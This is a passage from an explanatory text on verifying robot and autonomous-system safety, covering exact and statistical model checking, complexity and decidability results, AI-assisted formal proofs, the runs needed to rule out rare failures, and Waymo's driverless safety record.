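Tools have often run only the first of these sequences and stopped when the values hardly changed, which can give a badly wrong answer. If the door were so stiff that a push opened it with probability 0.0000007 and jammed it with probability 0.00000005, the right answer would still be 0.933. But the first round would change the value by less than a millionth, and a tool that stops at changes of that size would report a probability of almost zero. Running both sequences until they nearly meet avoids this problem.

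In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) list such unsound algorithms among four sources of error in probabilistic model checkers, along with ordinary bugs, rounding, and faults in third-party software that the tools use. They propose that the tool produce a *certificate* that a much simpler program can check. To certify that the pushing robot succeeds with probability at most 0.94, it is enough to substitute 0.94 into the equation, which gives 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.94 = 0.935. Because the result is no larger than 0.94, a theorem about such equations guarantees that the true value isn't either. A lower bound needs slightly more, because a state that only leads back to itself would satisfy its equation with any value. The certificate therefore also includes distances to the goal, which show that the robot can get there.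 Chatterjee and colleagues proved their method sound in a proof assistant and generated the checking program from that proof.

In *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) note that the popular algorithms can take exponential time in the worst case. In experiments with two model checkers, they nevertheless found optimistic value iteration to be a sensible default. This algorithm approximates the value from below, guesses an upper bound and then checks the guess.

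None of these methods avoids state explosion. Every reachable state has its own equation, so the tool must handle every state, as in an exhaustive search, and also store a number for each. Decision diagrams help here too. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study of the Bluetooth protocol that analysed Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states. They attribute such successes partly to the regularity of these protocols, so decision diagrams may help less with a less regular model, such as an office building in which every door has its own odds.

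### Estimating the value from random runs

*Statistical model checking* avoids the equations by generating many random runs of the model and counting how many satisfy the formula. This resembles RHINO's projections, but the user first chooses a margin of error ε and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it, and these determine the number of runs.

Suppose each run satisfies the formula with probability p, and a fraction p̂ of n independent runs satisfy it. Let Xᵢ be 1 if run i satisfies the formula and 0 if not. For any positive number λ, the average value of e^(λ(Xᵢ − p)) is at most e^(λ²/8), by Hoeffding's lemma. Because the runs are independent, the average of the product of these terms over all n runs is at most e^(nλ²/8). If p̂ is too high by ε or more, the product is at least e^(λnε). By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most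 its average divided by that level, so the probability of such an error is at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). This bound is smallest when λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

The chance that p̂ is too low by ε or more has the same bound. Both errors together should have a probability of at most δ, so we need 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

| Margin ε | Runs for 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) | Runs for 99% confidence (δ = 0.01) |
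|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra runs, but a margin ten times as narrow takes a hundred times as many. The formula doesn't include the number of states, so the three-state door and a model of a whole building need the same 18,445 runs, although each run of the building model takes longer. At RHINO's rate of about one projection per second, 18,445 runs would take about five hours.

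The formula also requires more runs than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. It needs at most 9,701 runs for a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, and gives a narrower interval if p is close to 0 or 1.

Some common methods err in the other direction and are wrong more often than their stated confidence allows. The textbook interval, based on the normal distribution, has a width of zero if every run succeeds, so after 20 successful runs it would put the probability at exactly 1. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of the available tools and found that five of eight used a sound method for probabilities when the user fixes the number of runs, but only two of ten did when the user fixes the margin. Several of the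 others recalculate an interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. A lucky streak then affects both the estimate and the decision to stop, so the stated confidence no longer holds.

Sampling only needs a model that a computer can run, so it can handle models that other methods can't. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, describe a circuit that converts analogue signals to digital ones. A reachability analysis, of the kind used for hybrid automata, had taken hours for signals of up to 31 sampling points. Random simulation handled signals of 24,000 points in seconds, though without the reachability analysis's guarantee for every input.

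Two restrictions are important for robots. Each run has to end with a verdict, which is easiest if the requirement has a time limit. The model also has to be fully probabilistic, so someone has to replace any nondeterministic choice with probabilities or a strategy before the runs begin.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Often an engineer needs only a yes or no answer, such as whether the door opens within two tries at least 80% of the time. If the true probability were 79.99%, no reasonable number of runs could show whether it was below 80%. The engineer therefore chooses an *indifference region*, say from 75% to 85%, in which either answer is acceptable. RHINO's rule of reporting a flaw seen in two of five projections has the same form, with the thresholds τ and θ as the ends of the region.

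That rule fixes the number of runs beforehand. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test*, which determines after each run whether to continue, and Younes later applied it to model checking. The test tracks the probability of the results so far if the true success rate is 75%, the lower end of the region, divided by their probability if it is 85%, the upper end. This ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88, and each failure multiplies it by 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67.

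To keep the probability of each kind of wrong answer at about 5%, the test stops with "no" once the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and with "yes" once it falls to 0.05/0.95, about 0.053. (Legay and Delahaye's overview accidentally swaps the two verdicts.) Six failures in a row are enough for a "no", and 24 successes in a row are enough for a "yes". The jamming door, whose true value is 87.5%, needs about 65 runs on average, while a door at exactly 80% needs about 150. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates needs about 170, whatever the door's true value.

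Wald's limits are slightly approximate. They keep the sum of the two error probabilities within the requested total, but one of the two may exceed its own target. In practice, both usually stay below their targets. Legay and Delahaye report an example from Younes's thesis with targets of 20% and 10%, where 10,000 repetitions of the test gave error rates of about 17.5% and 8.2%.

### Service robots that calculate their odds

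The longest-running use of these methods on real robots was in STRANDS, a European project that put mobile robots into offices and a care home. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner that ran there for more than eight months in total.

The model is a Markov decision process built on a map of places and the routes between them. For each route, the robot uses records of its earlier journeys to estimate the probability of getting through at a given time of day and the time the journey will take. The user writes the task in temporal logic. The planner first maximises the probability of completing the whole task. If several strategies are equally good, it selects those that complete as much of the task as possible when part of it is impossible, and from those it chooses the quickest.

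A simulated example shows the effect of this order. A robot has to visit three rooms, each behind a door that is open with probability 0.9, without first entering a spot where it might block a fire exit. The shortest route has a 20% chance of ending at that spot, so the planner takes a detour. The task then succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, because all three doors have to be open. Taking the risky route once before the last room would reduce this to about 0.58. The planner calculates an expected time of 17.27 seconds, or 18.27 if the task succeeds and 14.58 if it fails. Failed runs are shorter because the robot visits fewer rooms.

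The largest real site was an innovation centre in Milton Keynes, England, covering more than 2,000 square metres. The map had 94 places and four doors that someone had to hold open. For one task, the robot collected an object from one person, carried it to another, and returned it if the recipient didn't take it. The model had 10,976 states, or 16,672 after the planner added a record of the task's progress. Building and solving the model and turning the result into commands took less than seven seconds.

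A robot can calculate probabilities for a whole building while it is working if the model is coarse. "Drive to the next place" is a single action here, with a few possible outcomes, and the model can't represent RHINO's sonars or a plate slipping out of a gripper. Adding a door at least roughly doubles the number of states, because the model has to record what the robot knows about each door. Lacerda and colleagues don't report how often real deliveries succeeded compared with the calculated odds, so the months of operation are good evidence that the planner is practical, but they don't show that a calculated 0.729 means success in 73% of trips.

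### A wheel loader that avoided collisions 36 times

Gu, Marinescu and colleagues, in *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles*, used statistical model checking for a prototype of a driverless wheel loader, a machine that moves earth and rock on construction sites. Gu (2020), in *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles*, explains how they divided the problem. Mission planning takes place on a discrete map, where a model checker can search every state. Driving involves continuous motion and unforeseen obstacles, so they settled for sampling there.

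The driving model is a set of hybrid automata. Differential equations describe the loader's position, direction and speed, and other automata represent the three processes of its control software and the scheduler that runs them. The model includes the collision-avoidance algorithm as program code. This algorithm treats moving objects somewhat like magnets that repel each other. Finding an invariant for it would be hard, but simulation only requires running the code.

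The test map measured 55 by 55 units and had five fixed obstacles, two obstacles moving on set courses, and a third moving obstacle that appeared during the run. From 36 runs, the tool UPPAAL SMC estimated, with 95% confidence, that the probability of the loader avoiding all collisions for 110 units of time was between 0.902606 and 1. It calculated the same interval for the requirements about following the planned path and arriving on time.

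These figures imply that all 36 runs succeeded. The lower limit is 0.025^(1/36), which the Clopper-Pearson method gives for 36 successes in 36 runs, and 36 is the smallest number of consecutive successes that makes the interval narrower than 0.1. Budde and colleagues classify the tool's current default, which stops the runs once the interval reaches a given width, as unsound in general. The default does little harm here, because a loader that collided in one run out of ten would complete 36 runs without a collision only about 2% of the time.

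But a loader that collided in one run out of fifty would still produce this result 48% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that a heavy machine is safe to operate near people, although it is good evidence that the design basically works. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic model of driving allowed only probabilistic verification. They could have required a much narrower interval, which would have taken more computing time.

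### What does each kind of answer establish?

In a finite Markov chain, every state that the robot can reach has a positive probability of being reached. If the calculated probability of a collision is exactly zero, then no execution contains a collision, so the result is as good as a proof of safety, which an estimate from random runs can't be. The result still holds if someone corrects the probabilities in the model, as long as no impossible step becomes possible. However, a probability of one doesn't prove that something happens in every execution, as the earlier example of the letter showed.

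Values between zero and one depend on the odds in the model. Given those odds, the pushing robot's 0.933 is as mathematically certain as a proof, and it is useful when the robot can fail and a proof that it always succeeds is therefore impossible. An engineer can use it to work out how much a better lock would help, but not to predict whether the next push will jam the door.

The 95% confidence in an estimate is separate from the robot's 0.933 probability of success. It is how often the estimation method gives an interval that contains the true value. An unlucky set of runs can produce a wrong interval with no sign of the error. This matters more when a robot has many requirements. If an engineer checks 20 of them independently, each at exactly 95% confidence, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is 64%. To keep the total risk at 5%, each check should have a δ of 0.0025, which raises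 the number of runs for a margin of 0.01 from 18,445 to about 33,400.

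## Why a likely flaw is easier to find than its absence is to prove

Random sampling needs no more runs for a large model than for a small one, and Beetz and Grosskreutz counted this among the advantages of their projections. The full argument for sampling has four steps:

1. One bad execution is enough to show that a controller has a flaw. To show that it has none, you have to account for every execution.
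2. If the flaw is frequent, a few random executions will probably include a bad one.
3. The number of executions you need depends on how frequent the flaw is and how sure you want to be, but not on the number of states.
4. A robot can therefore detect likely flaws with the same few simulations however large its model is, while an exhaustive search usually takes longer as the model grows.

If a flaw makes half of all executions fail, five random executions will all miss it about 3% of the time, whether the model has 120 states or 10²⁰.

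The opening step is true but supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. A proof can account for every execution without examining each one. The proof about the braking robot covered infinitely many executions in one paragraph. And if only one execution among a trillion is bad, a search may have to go through nearly all of them to find it, which is about as much work as establishing that there is none. The argument therefore depends mostly on the flaw being likely.

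### How hard is each question?

Complexity theory makes this precise. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk) studies how hard it is to decide whether a given plan reaches a goal with a probability greater than θ. This is a question about flaws if the goal is the set of states in which something has gone wrong. The paper describes each model compactly, as a list of n true-or-false facts with rules for how each action changes them, so the model covers 2ⁿ states.

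One of their proofs uses a model with a single action, which tosses a fair coin for each variable in a logical formula and then evaluates the formula. Suppose the flaw occurs if the formula is true. For the formula (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃), four of the eight possible outcomes make it true, so the flaw has a probability of exactly one half.

Asking whether the flaw can happen at all amounts to asking whether any combination of values makes the formula true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes" answer, and here that evidence is a bad execution. Littman and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their construction when θ is zero.

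*Is its probability greater than exactly one half?* The answer is "yes" if most combinations make the formula true. This problem is complete for PP, a class that contains all of NP and is probably larger. For the formula above the answer is "no", but it would be "yes" if one more combination made the formula true. With 40 variables there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the answer can still depend on one of them.

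If we know that a flaw's probability is either above 50% or below 5%, eleven random runs are enough to tell which. If we report the flaw only when it appears at least three times, the chance of a wrong answer is below 5% in either case. The same number of runs works for 40 variables or 4,000. Each run is also quick because, as Littman and colleagues point out, a program can draw the next state by going through the facts in order and tossing a weighted coin for each.

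Making an exact comparison is at least as hard as deciding whether the flaw exists, but allowing a gap between the thresholds makes the question easy.

| Question about the flaw | Short executions | Executions of any length |
|---|---|---|
| Can it happen? | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it impossible? | co-NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Is its probability greater than exactly θ? | PP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
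| Is its probability above θ or below τ, for a fixed gap? | A fixed number of quick simulations | PSPACE-complete |

A flaw always has a short piece of evidence, the bad execution, where "short" means that the number of steps is no larger than the size of the model's description. The absence of a flaw may have no evidence short enough to check quickly, although a simple invariant serves as such evidence when one exists. Complexity theory formalizes this asymmetry as the difference between NP and co-NP. However, a program that always decides whether a flaw exists also decides whether it is absent, so the two questions are equally hard for an algorithm that must answer every case.

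The last column shows a condition that the four steps leave out. A flaw is easy to find by simulation only if it is likely *within a time that the simulator can cover*. Littman and colleagues proved that evaluating a plan with loops is PSPACE-complete even if nothing in the model is random. In such a model every flaw has a probability of zero or one, so the gap is as wide as it can be, but the bad execution may be extremely long. For example, 60 true-or-false facts can serve as a binary counter that goes up by one at each step and triggers a flaw when it is full. The flaw is certain to occur, but a simulator running a billion steps per second would need more than 36 years to reach it. RHINO's projections met the condition because they ended with the current delivery tour.

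These results also have limits as evidence against exhaustive checking. They describe the worst case, and they imply long running times only if NP, PP and PSPACE are harder than the problems computers can solve quickly, which almost everyone believes but nobody has proved. Littman and colleagues mention early experiments in which randomly generated PP problems behaved much like NP problems, for which good heuristics exist. The difficulty also depends on the model being described compactly. If the model lists its states one by one, a computer can calculate the probability in a time that grows only moderately with the length of the list, so there is no need to rely on sampling for a corridor robot with 120 states.

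### Proofs that a collision can happen

Some classes of models with continuous motion are undecidable, so the comparison is about which true claims have proofs at all. In differential dynamic logic, [α] φ means that φ holds after every run of a program α, and ⟨α⟩ φ means that φ holds after at least one run. "The robot can hit the box" is therefore ⟨α⟩ d < 0. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) proves that every true claim of this second kind has a proof, provided that the claim is *robust*.

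A robust claim stays true if the values in it change by a small enough amount. If x is 1, the claim x > 0 is robust. The claim −x² ≥ x² isn't robust, because it is true only if x is exactly 0. Abou El Wafa and Platzer ensure robustness by requiring strict inequalities (<, >) in whatever you want to prove and weak ones (≤, ≥) in whatever you assume. They argue that this restricts engineers very little. For instance, a controller can't check that a measured distance exactly equals a given number, but it can check that the two differ by less than 0.1.

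For example, the corridor robot's faulty acceleration rule reserved too little room for braking, so the claim "some run of this controller ends with d < 0" is true. The claim is also robust when written with strict inequalities, so it has a proof, and a computer that searches systematically will find one.

The theorem's proof reduces such a claim to arithmetic. If the claim holds for some starting position, it also holds for positions very close by, so the proof can use one that is a fraction. For a loop, some fixed number of rounds is enough. For a differential equation, the proof replaces the motion with many small straight steps and bounds the error, which can be made small enough not to matter. The result is a statement about real numbers that an algorithm can decide.

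Unlike a few random runs, this search would also find a flaw that is extremely improbable. But the theorem puts no useful limit on how long it takes, and if the claim is false, the search may never end. It is sure to end if all the quantities are bounded and the claim isn't on the borderline between true and false. Abou El Wafa and Platzer acknowledge that such borderline claims are generally difficult to recognize. They leave an implementation in the theorem prover KeYmaera X to future work.

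No theorem of this strength can exist for safety claims about programs with loops. A loop can count 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, so its safety can depend on whether some condition holds for every whole number. The condition might be that the number doesn't encode a solution to a particular polynomial equation. Trying the numbers in order will find a solution if there is one, but if there isn't, there may be no way to prove it, because Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can recognise all the equations without whole-number solutions.

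### Safety claims that also have proofs

But robots are not much like programs that count forever. Abou El Wafa and Platzer's theorem covers safety claims if the program has no loops and the motion stays within given limits. A fixed number of control cycles meets the first condition, because you can write the cycles out one after another. So if "the robot hits nothing in its next thousand decisions" is robustly true, it has a proof in principle.

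Other researchers have gone further by relying more on robustness. Abou El Wafa and Platzer cite Stefan Ratschan's 2014 result that the safety of nonlinear hybrid systems is "quasi-decidable", meaning roughly that an algorithm succeeds on every system that would still be safe after a small disturbance. They also cite Martin Fränzle's 1999 paper "An ounce of realism can save an infinity of states", which covers a more restricted class of systems. The tool dReach, by Soonho Kong and colleagues, lets the user choose an error δ. For a limited number of jumps, it either proves the system safe or reports that a change of size δ could make it unsafe.

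These results are consistent with the example of the loop that counts forever, because that loop needs a number without an upper limit. A robot stays inside a building, and if a few millimetres make no difference to its safety, only a finite number of its positions are worth distinguishing. For a robot with some margin for error, the theoretical obstacle to proving safety is therefore much smaller than the word "undecidable" suggests, and the main obstacle is the amount of computation.

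### A robot that drops a block

A recent experiment with ordinary robot software gives some idea of that difference in computation. *AS2FM* (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that translates a complete robot program, including its behaviour tree, timers and the messages between its parts, into a network of Markov decision processes for the statistical model checker SMC Storm.

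The test case was an assembly robot that moves a block and may drop it. The model used 14 state machines to represent the behaviour tree, the robot's skills for moving and recovering the block, and the connections between them. The requirement was that the robot either completes the move or, if it has to abort, starts to recover the block within a time limit.

The checker reported that the requirement held with probability 0.499. The runs that violated it showed that the tree checked for a fallen block only before the move started, so it did not detect a block that fell on the way. Blocks fell half the time in the model, so a probability of 0.499 means that nearly every drop led to a failure. Replacing one of the tree's sequence nodes with a "reactive sequence", which repeats the check while the robot moves, raised the reported probability to 1. The checker takes less than a second to run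 on a laptop.

This flaw was likely, and therefore easy to find. The checker was set to estimate probabilities to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. That takes thousands of runs when the probability is near one half, but ten runs would have exposed this flaw 99.9% of the time.

The "probability 1" reported after the repair is also an estimate with a margin of 0.01, so a robot that still failed to recover one block in 200 would be within that margin. Henkel and colleagues wrote that the result confirmed that the implementation works as expected, which is more than the estimate can show. They acknowledge elsewhere that the method can miss rare cases.

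Henkel and colleagues also compared their tool, AS2FM, with the exhaustive checker BehaVerify on one of BehaVerify's own examples, in which a robot has to reach randomly placed goals on a square grid. BehaVerify was faster on grids with sides of up to 110 cells, and AS2FM was faster on larger ones. The researchers describe AS2FM's running time as growing linearly with the size of the grid and BehaVerify's as growing exponentially.

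The linear growth follows from the argument, because the number of runs stays the same and each run gets longer roughly in proportion to the distance the robot has to travel. "Exponentially" may be too strong. If a state records the positions of the robot and the goal, an n × n grid has n⁴ states, or about 146 million for n = 110. That number grows steeply with n, but not exponentially.

The crossover also comes at a fairly large grid size. Serbinowska and colleagues had published results for this robot on grids of up to 30 × 30, well within the range where BehaVerify was faster. BehaVerify's guarantee is stronger too. It treats the position of each new goal as a nondeterministic choice and explores every possibility, so a positive result covers all of them, while AS2FM's result covers only the goals that came up in its sampled runs. For a moderately large model, the exhaustive check is therefore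 both quicker and more informative. Sampling becomes useful when the model is too large to check exhaustively, and AS2FM's models will reach that size sooner because they represent timers and messages in more detail.

### When the argument fails

It takes about three million random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that affects one execution in a million. That number doesn't depend on how many states the system has, but an exhaustive search may finish sooner.

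Detecting likely flaws also takes more projections when the gap between the thresholds is narrower. According to Beetz and Grosskreutz, recognising flaws with a probability above 10% takes 100 projections if the robot should ignore flaws below 0.1%, but 392 if it should ignore those below 5%. As the two thresholds approach each other, the number of projections grows without limit, and the problem becomes the exact comparison that is PP-complete.

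A harder problem is that the right probabilities may be unknown. The flaw in the assembly robot was easy to find partly because someone had set the chance of a block falling to one half. If they had set it to one in a thousand, the same faulty tree would have met the requirement with a probability of about 0.999, which a margin of 0.01 doesn't distinguish from 1. An engineer who looked through all the runs might still have found a failure, but the estimated probability would have been reassuring. An exhaustive check would find the flaw however unlikely a fall was, as long as the model allowed one.

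This suggests that when the odds of trouble are unknown, it is sensible to simulate trouble much more often than anyone expects it to occur. The runs are then more likely to reveal mistakes in the program's logic, but the resulting probability no longer predicts anything about the real robot.

Some flaws never appear in a simulation. A finite run can't refute a liveness property, and the bad execution may have probability zero, like the one in which the corridor robot finds the door shut on every visit. Serbinowska and colleagues describe a drone that moves north, south, east or west at each tick, with no rule for choosing the direction. Their checker shows that the drone may never reach its goal, because it could go back and forth between north and south forever. If a simulator picks each direction at random, sampling finds nothing wrong. Which result is more useful depends on what chooses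 the direction in the real drone, because a faulty program could easily produce the back-and-forth movement.

### Do AI-written proofs change the balance?

Proofs have so far required a lot of human work, but the amount is falling quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years.

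The project began with sampling. Programmers had been testing these libraries by *fuzzing*, or running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether they crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the project automatically converted the fuzzing tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that the programs could not fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs came to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

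Those bugs don't refute the argument for sampling, which was only about likely flaws. But they do show that a long series of clean runs may establish little about unlikely ones, and that people often went without a proof because it was too much work, not because it was impossible.

Nobody has to trust the AI for this to work, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof a language model produces and makes the model try again. Kleppmann (2025) made this point in *Prediction* before most of these results appeared. He expected this to change the economics of verification completely.

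The checker can't determine whether the theorem is the right one to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells this expertise, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but it seems right. It also matters more for robots than for most software, because someone has to decide how well a robot's brakes work on a wet floor, whereas "the program never reads outside its memory" means the same thing for every library.

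AI is also making flaws easier to find. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break unwritten rules about how a program should behave. Such bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for. The paper describes four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. The drone that failed to land when its battery was critically low had this type of bug, because nobody had written down the requirement it violated.

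The proofs about the 123 libraries concern compiled code, which has no differential equations, but the same division of labour should also suit hybrid systems. The hard part of a proof in KeYmaera X is often finding an invariant, and the prover rejects a wrong guess just as Rocq rejects a wrong proof. The competition results for purely continuous problems give a rough idea of the possible gain. An AI could take over the 16 problems that KeYmaera X proved only with hand-written scripts. It might also prove some of the remaining 40, but the competition results give no evidence either way.

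Even if AI makes the labour of verification cheaper, the problem remains undecidable. Whatever proof system an AI uses, there will be safe programs whose safety it can't prove. If it fails to find a proof, we can't tell from that alone whether the program is unsafe, the proof is difficult, or no proof exists. This may matter less in practice, because engineers usually have a reason to think their controller is safe, which is often the outline of a proof. The examples behind the undecidability theorems, by contrast, are contrived programs that nobody would use to control a robot.

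Time is a more practical limit. RHINO had to decide whether to change its plan while it was driving down the corridor. A projection took a second or two whether or not the plan had a flaw, but there is no such bound on how long a search for a proof can take.

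## Rare failures and the number of trials they demand

RHINO could rely on a few seconds of simulation because its designers cared only about likely flaws. In safety work the important flaws are usually rare, since a robot that hit somebody on every tenth trip would never be released. One that hits somebody once in a million hours might well go on sale, and even five thousand projections would be unlikely to reveal the problem. This is the most serious objection to sampling.

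### Three divided by p

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. Then n runs all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure probability of p or more with 95% confidence, we need enough clean runs to make this at most 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The last step works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Conversely, n runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. The driverless wheel loader that avoided collisions in all 36 simulated runs could therefore still collide in as many as one run in twelve.

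To show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per run is below p, a tester needs 3/p runs if none fail, 4.7/p if one fails, and 6.3/p if two fail. For 99% confidence, the tester needs 4.6/p runs with no failures.

Measuring p takes many more runs than ruling it out. The number of failures in a long test varies by roughly its square root, so estimating p to within 20% with 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures.

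| Aim | Runs needed | If p is 1% | If p is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the first failure, on average | 1/p | 100 | 1 million |
| Rule out p, if every run is clean | 3/p | 299 | 3 million |
| Measure p to within 20% | 96/p | 9,600 | 96 million |

All three numbers grow as 1/p, so a failure that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many runs.

### The rates that standards require

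For industrial robots, the required failure rate for safety functions such as the emergency stop is close to one in a million per hour. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for these robots, required "Performance Level d" for such functions by default. A companion standard, ISO 13849-1, defines this level as between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect people, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 divides robots into classes with different requirements, but level d remains typical for full-sized ones.

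Showing a failure rate below one in a million per hour takes 3 million failure-free hours by the 3/p rule, or about 340 years on one robot. The stricter end of level d takes 3,400 years. A hundred robots could finish the easier test in three and a half years if they all ran the same software in the conditions customers' robots will meet.

Large fleets need such rates because they accumulate hours quickly. A thousand robots working round the clock run for almost nine million hours a year, so one dangerous failure per million hours would mean nearly nine failures a year. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about airliners, whose critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

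Robot manufacturers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of relays, processors and other parts, and from how reliably the circuit detects its own faults, rather than testing for 340 years. This works for parts that wear out or break. Software faults are instead present from the first day, and for software the standards mostly prescribe careful development methods rather than a measured rate.

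### Why testing cannot reach such rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to measure a software failure rate directly. They used a typical aviation requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to the first failure is ten billion hours. That would take more than a million years with a single test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

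Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of its inputs with one bug removed and on fewer than one in a thousand with six removed. They fitted a curve to this trend and extended it. For a program that handles ten inputs per second, as a flight controller does, the curve reached the required failure rate after 23 bugs were removed, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

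Littlewood and Strigini explain that such progress slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures are found and removed early, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures. In one set of test data, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the one it removes, so testing can give confidence in the repaired program only if it is run for a long time again.

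They also ask what a clean record is worth to someone with no prior opinion about the program. Under their model of such ignorance, the probability that a program survives another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. To put the odds that the next hour will be safe at a million to one, the observer needs a million clean hours, the same order of magnitude as the 3/p rule gives. Prior knowledge helps, but someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must already believe roughly that figure before the test begins.

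Neither argument rules out measuring modest failure rates. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

Simulation also makes testing faster. If 1,000 computers each simulated a robot a hundred times faster than real time, they would complete 3 million hours in 30 hours, making it practical to test the robot standard, at least inside the simulator. The same computers would need about 34 years to complete the 30 billion failure-free hours required in the aviation example.

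### 271 million miles without a driver

Self-driving cars are the only robots with a public record long enough to test these arguments. In 2016, when Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

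That was their most optimistic case. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went into service.

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) had put the total at just over 220 million three months earlier. At that pace, it would have reached about 350 million by the end of November.

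The fleet has covered the distance that seemed out of reach in 2016, but it did so largely by carrying passengers. This fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, which was about evidence *before* release. The distance is still too short to support a firm conclusion about deaths. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, gives a national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024. At that rate we would expect 3.3 deaths in 271.3 million miles, and the chance of none would be 4%. The chance of no more than one would be 16%, so a single death would make the result inconclusive. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city traffic. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough.

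The figure of 11 billion miles applies to cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers. Showing that a much safer car is better may take far fewer miles. If the true death rate were 80% below the 2013 figure, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that it was lower.

The evidence on injuries is already strong. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The comparison uses police records from the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be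 about 74%.

In its September announcement, Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. Waymo estimated the difference in crashes and assumed one injured person per crash, so the number is less certain than "at least" suggests. The evidence for fewer injuries doesn't rest only on Waymo's own analysis. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road safety research institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and puts the rate of injury crashes 81% below that of human drivers.

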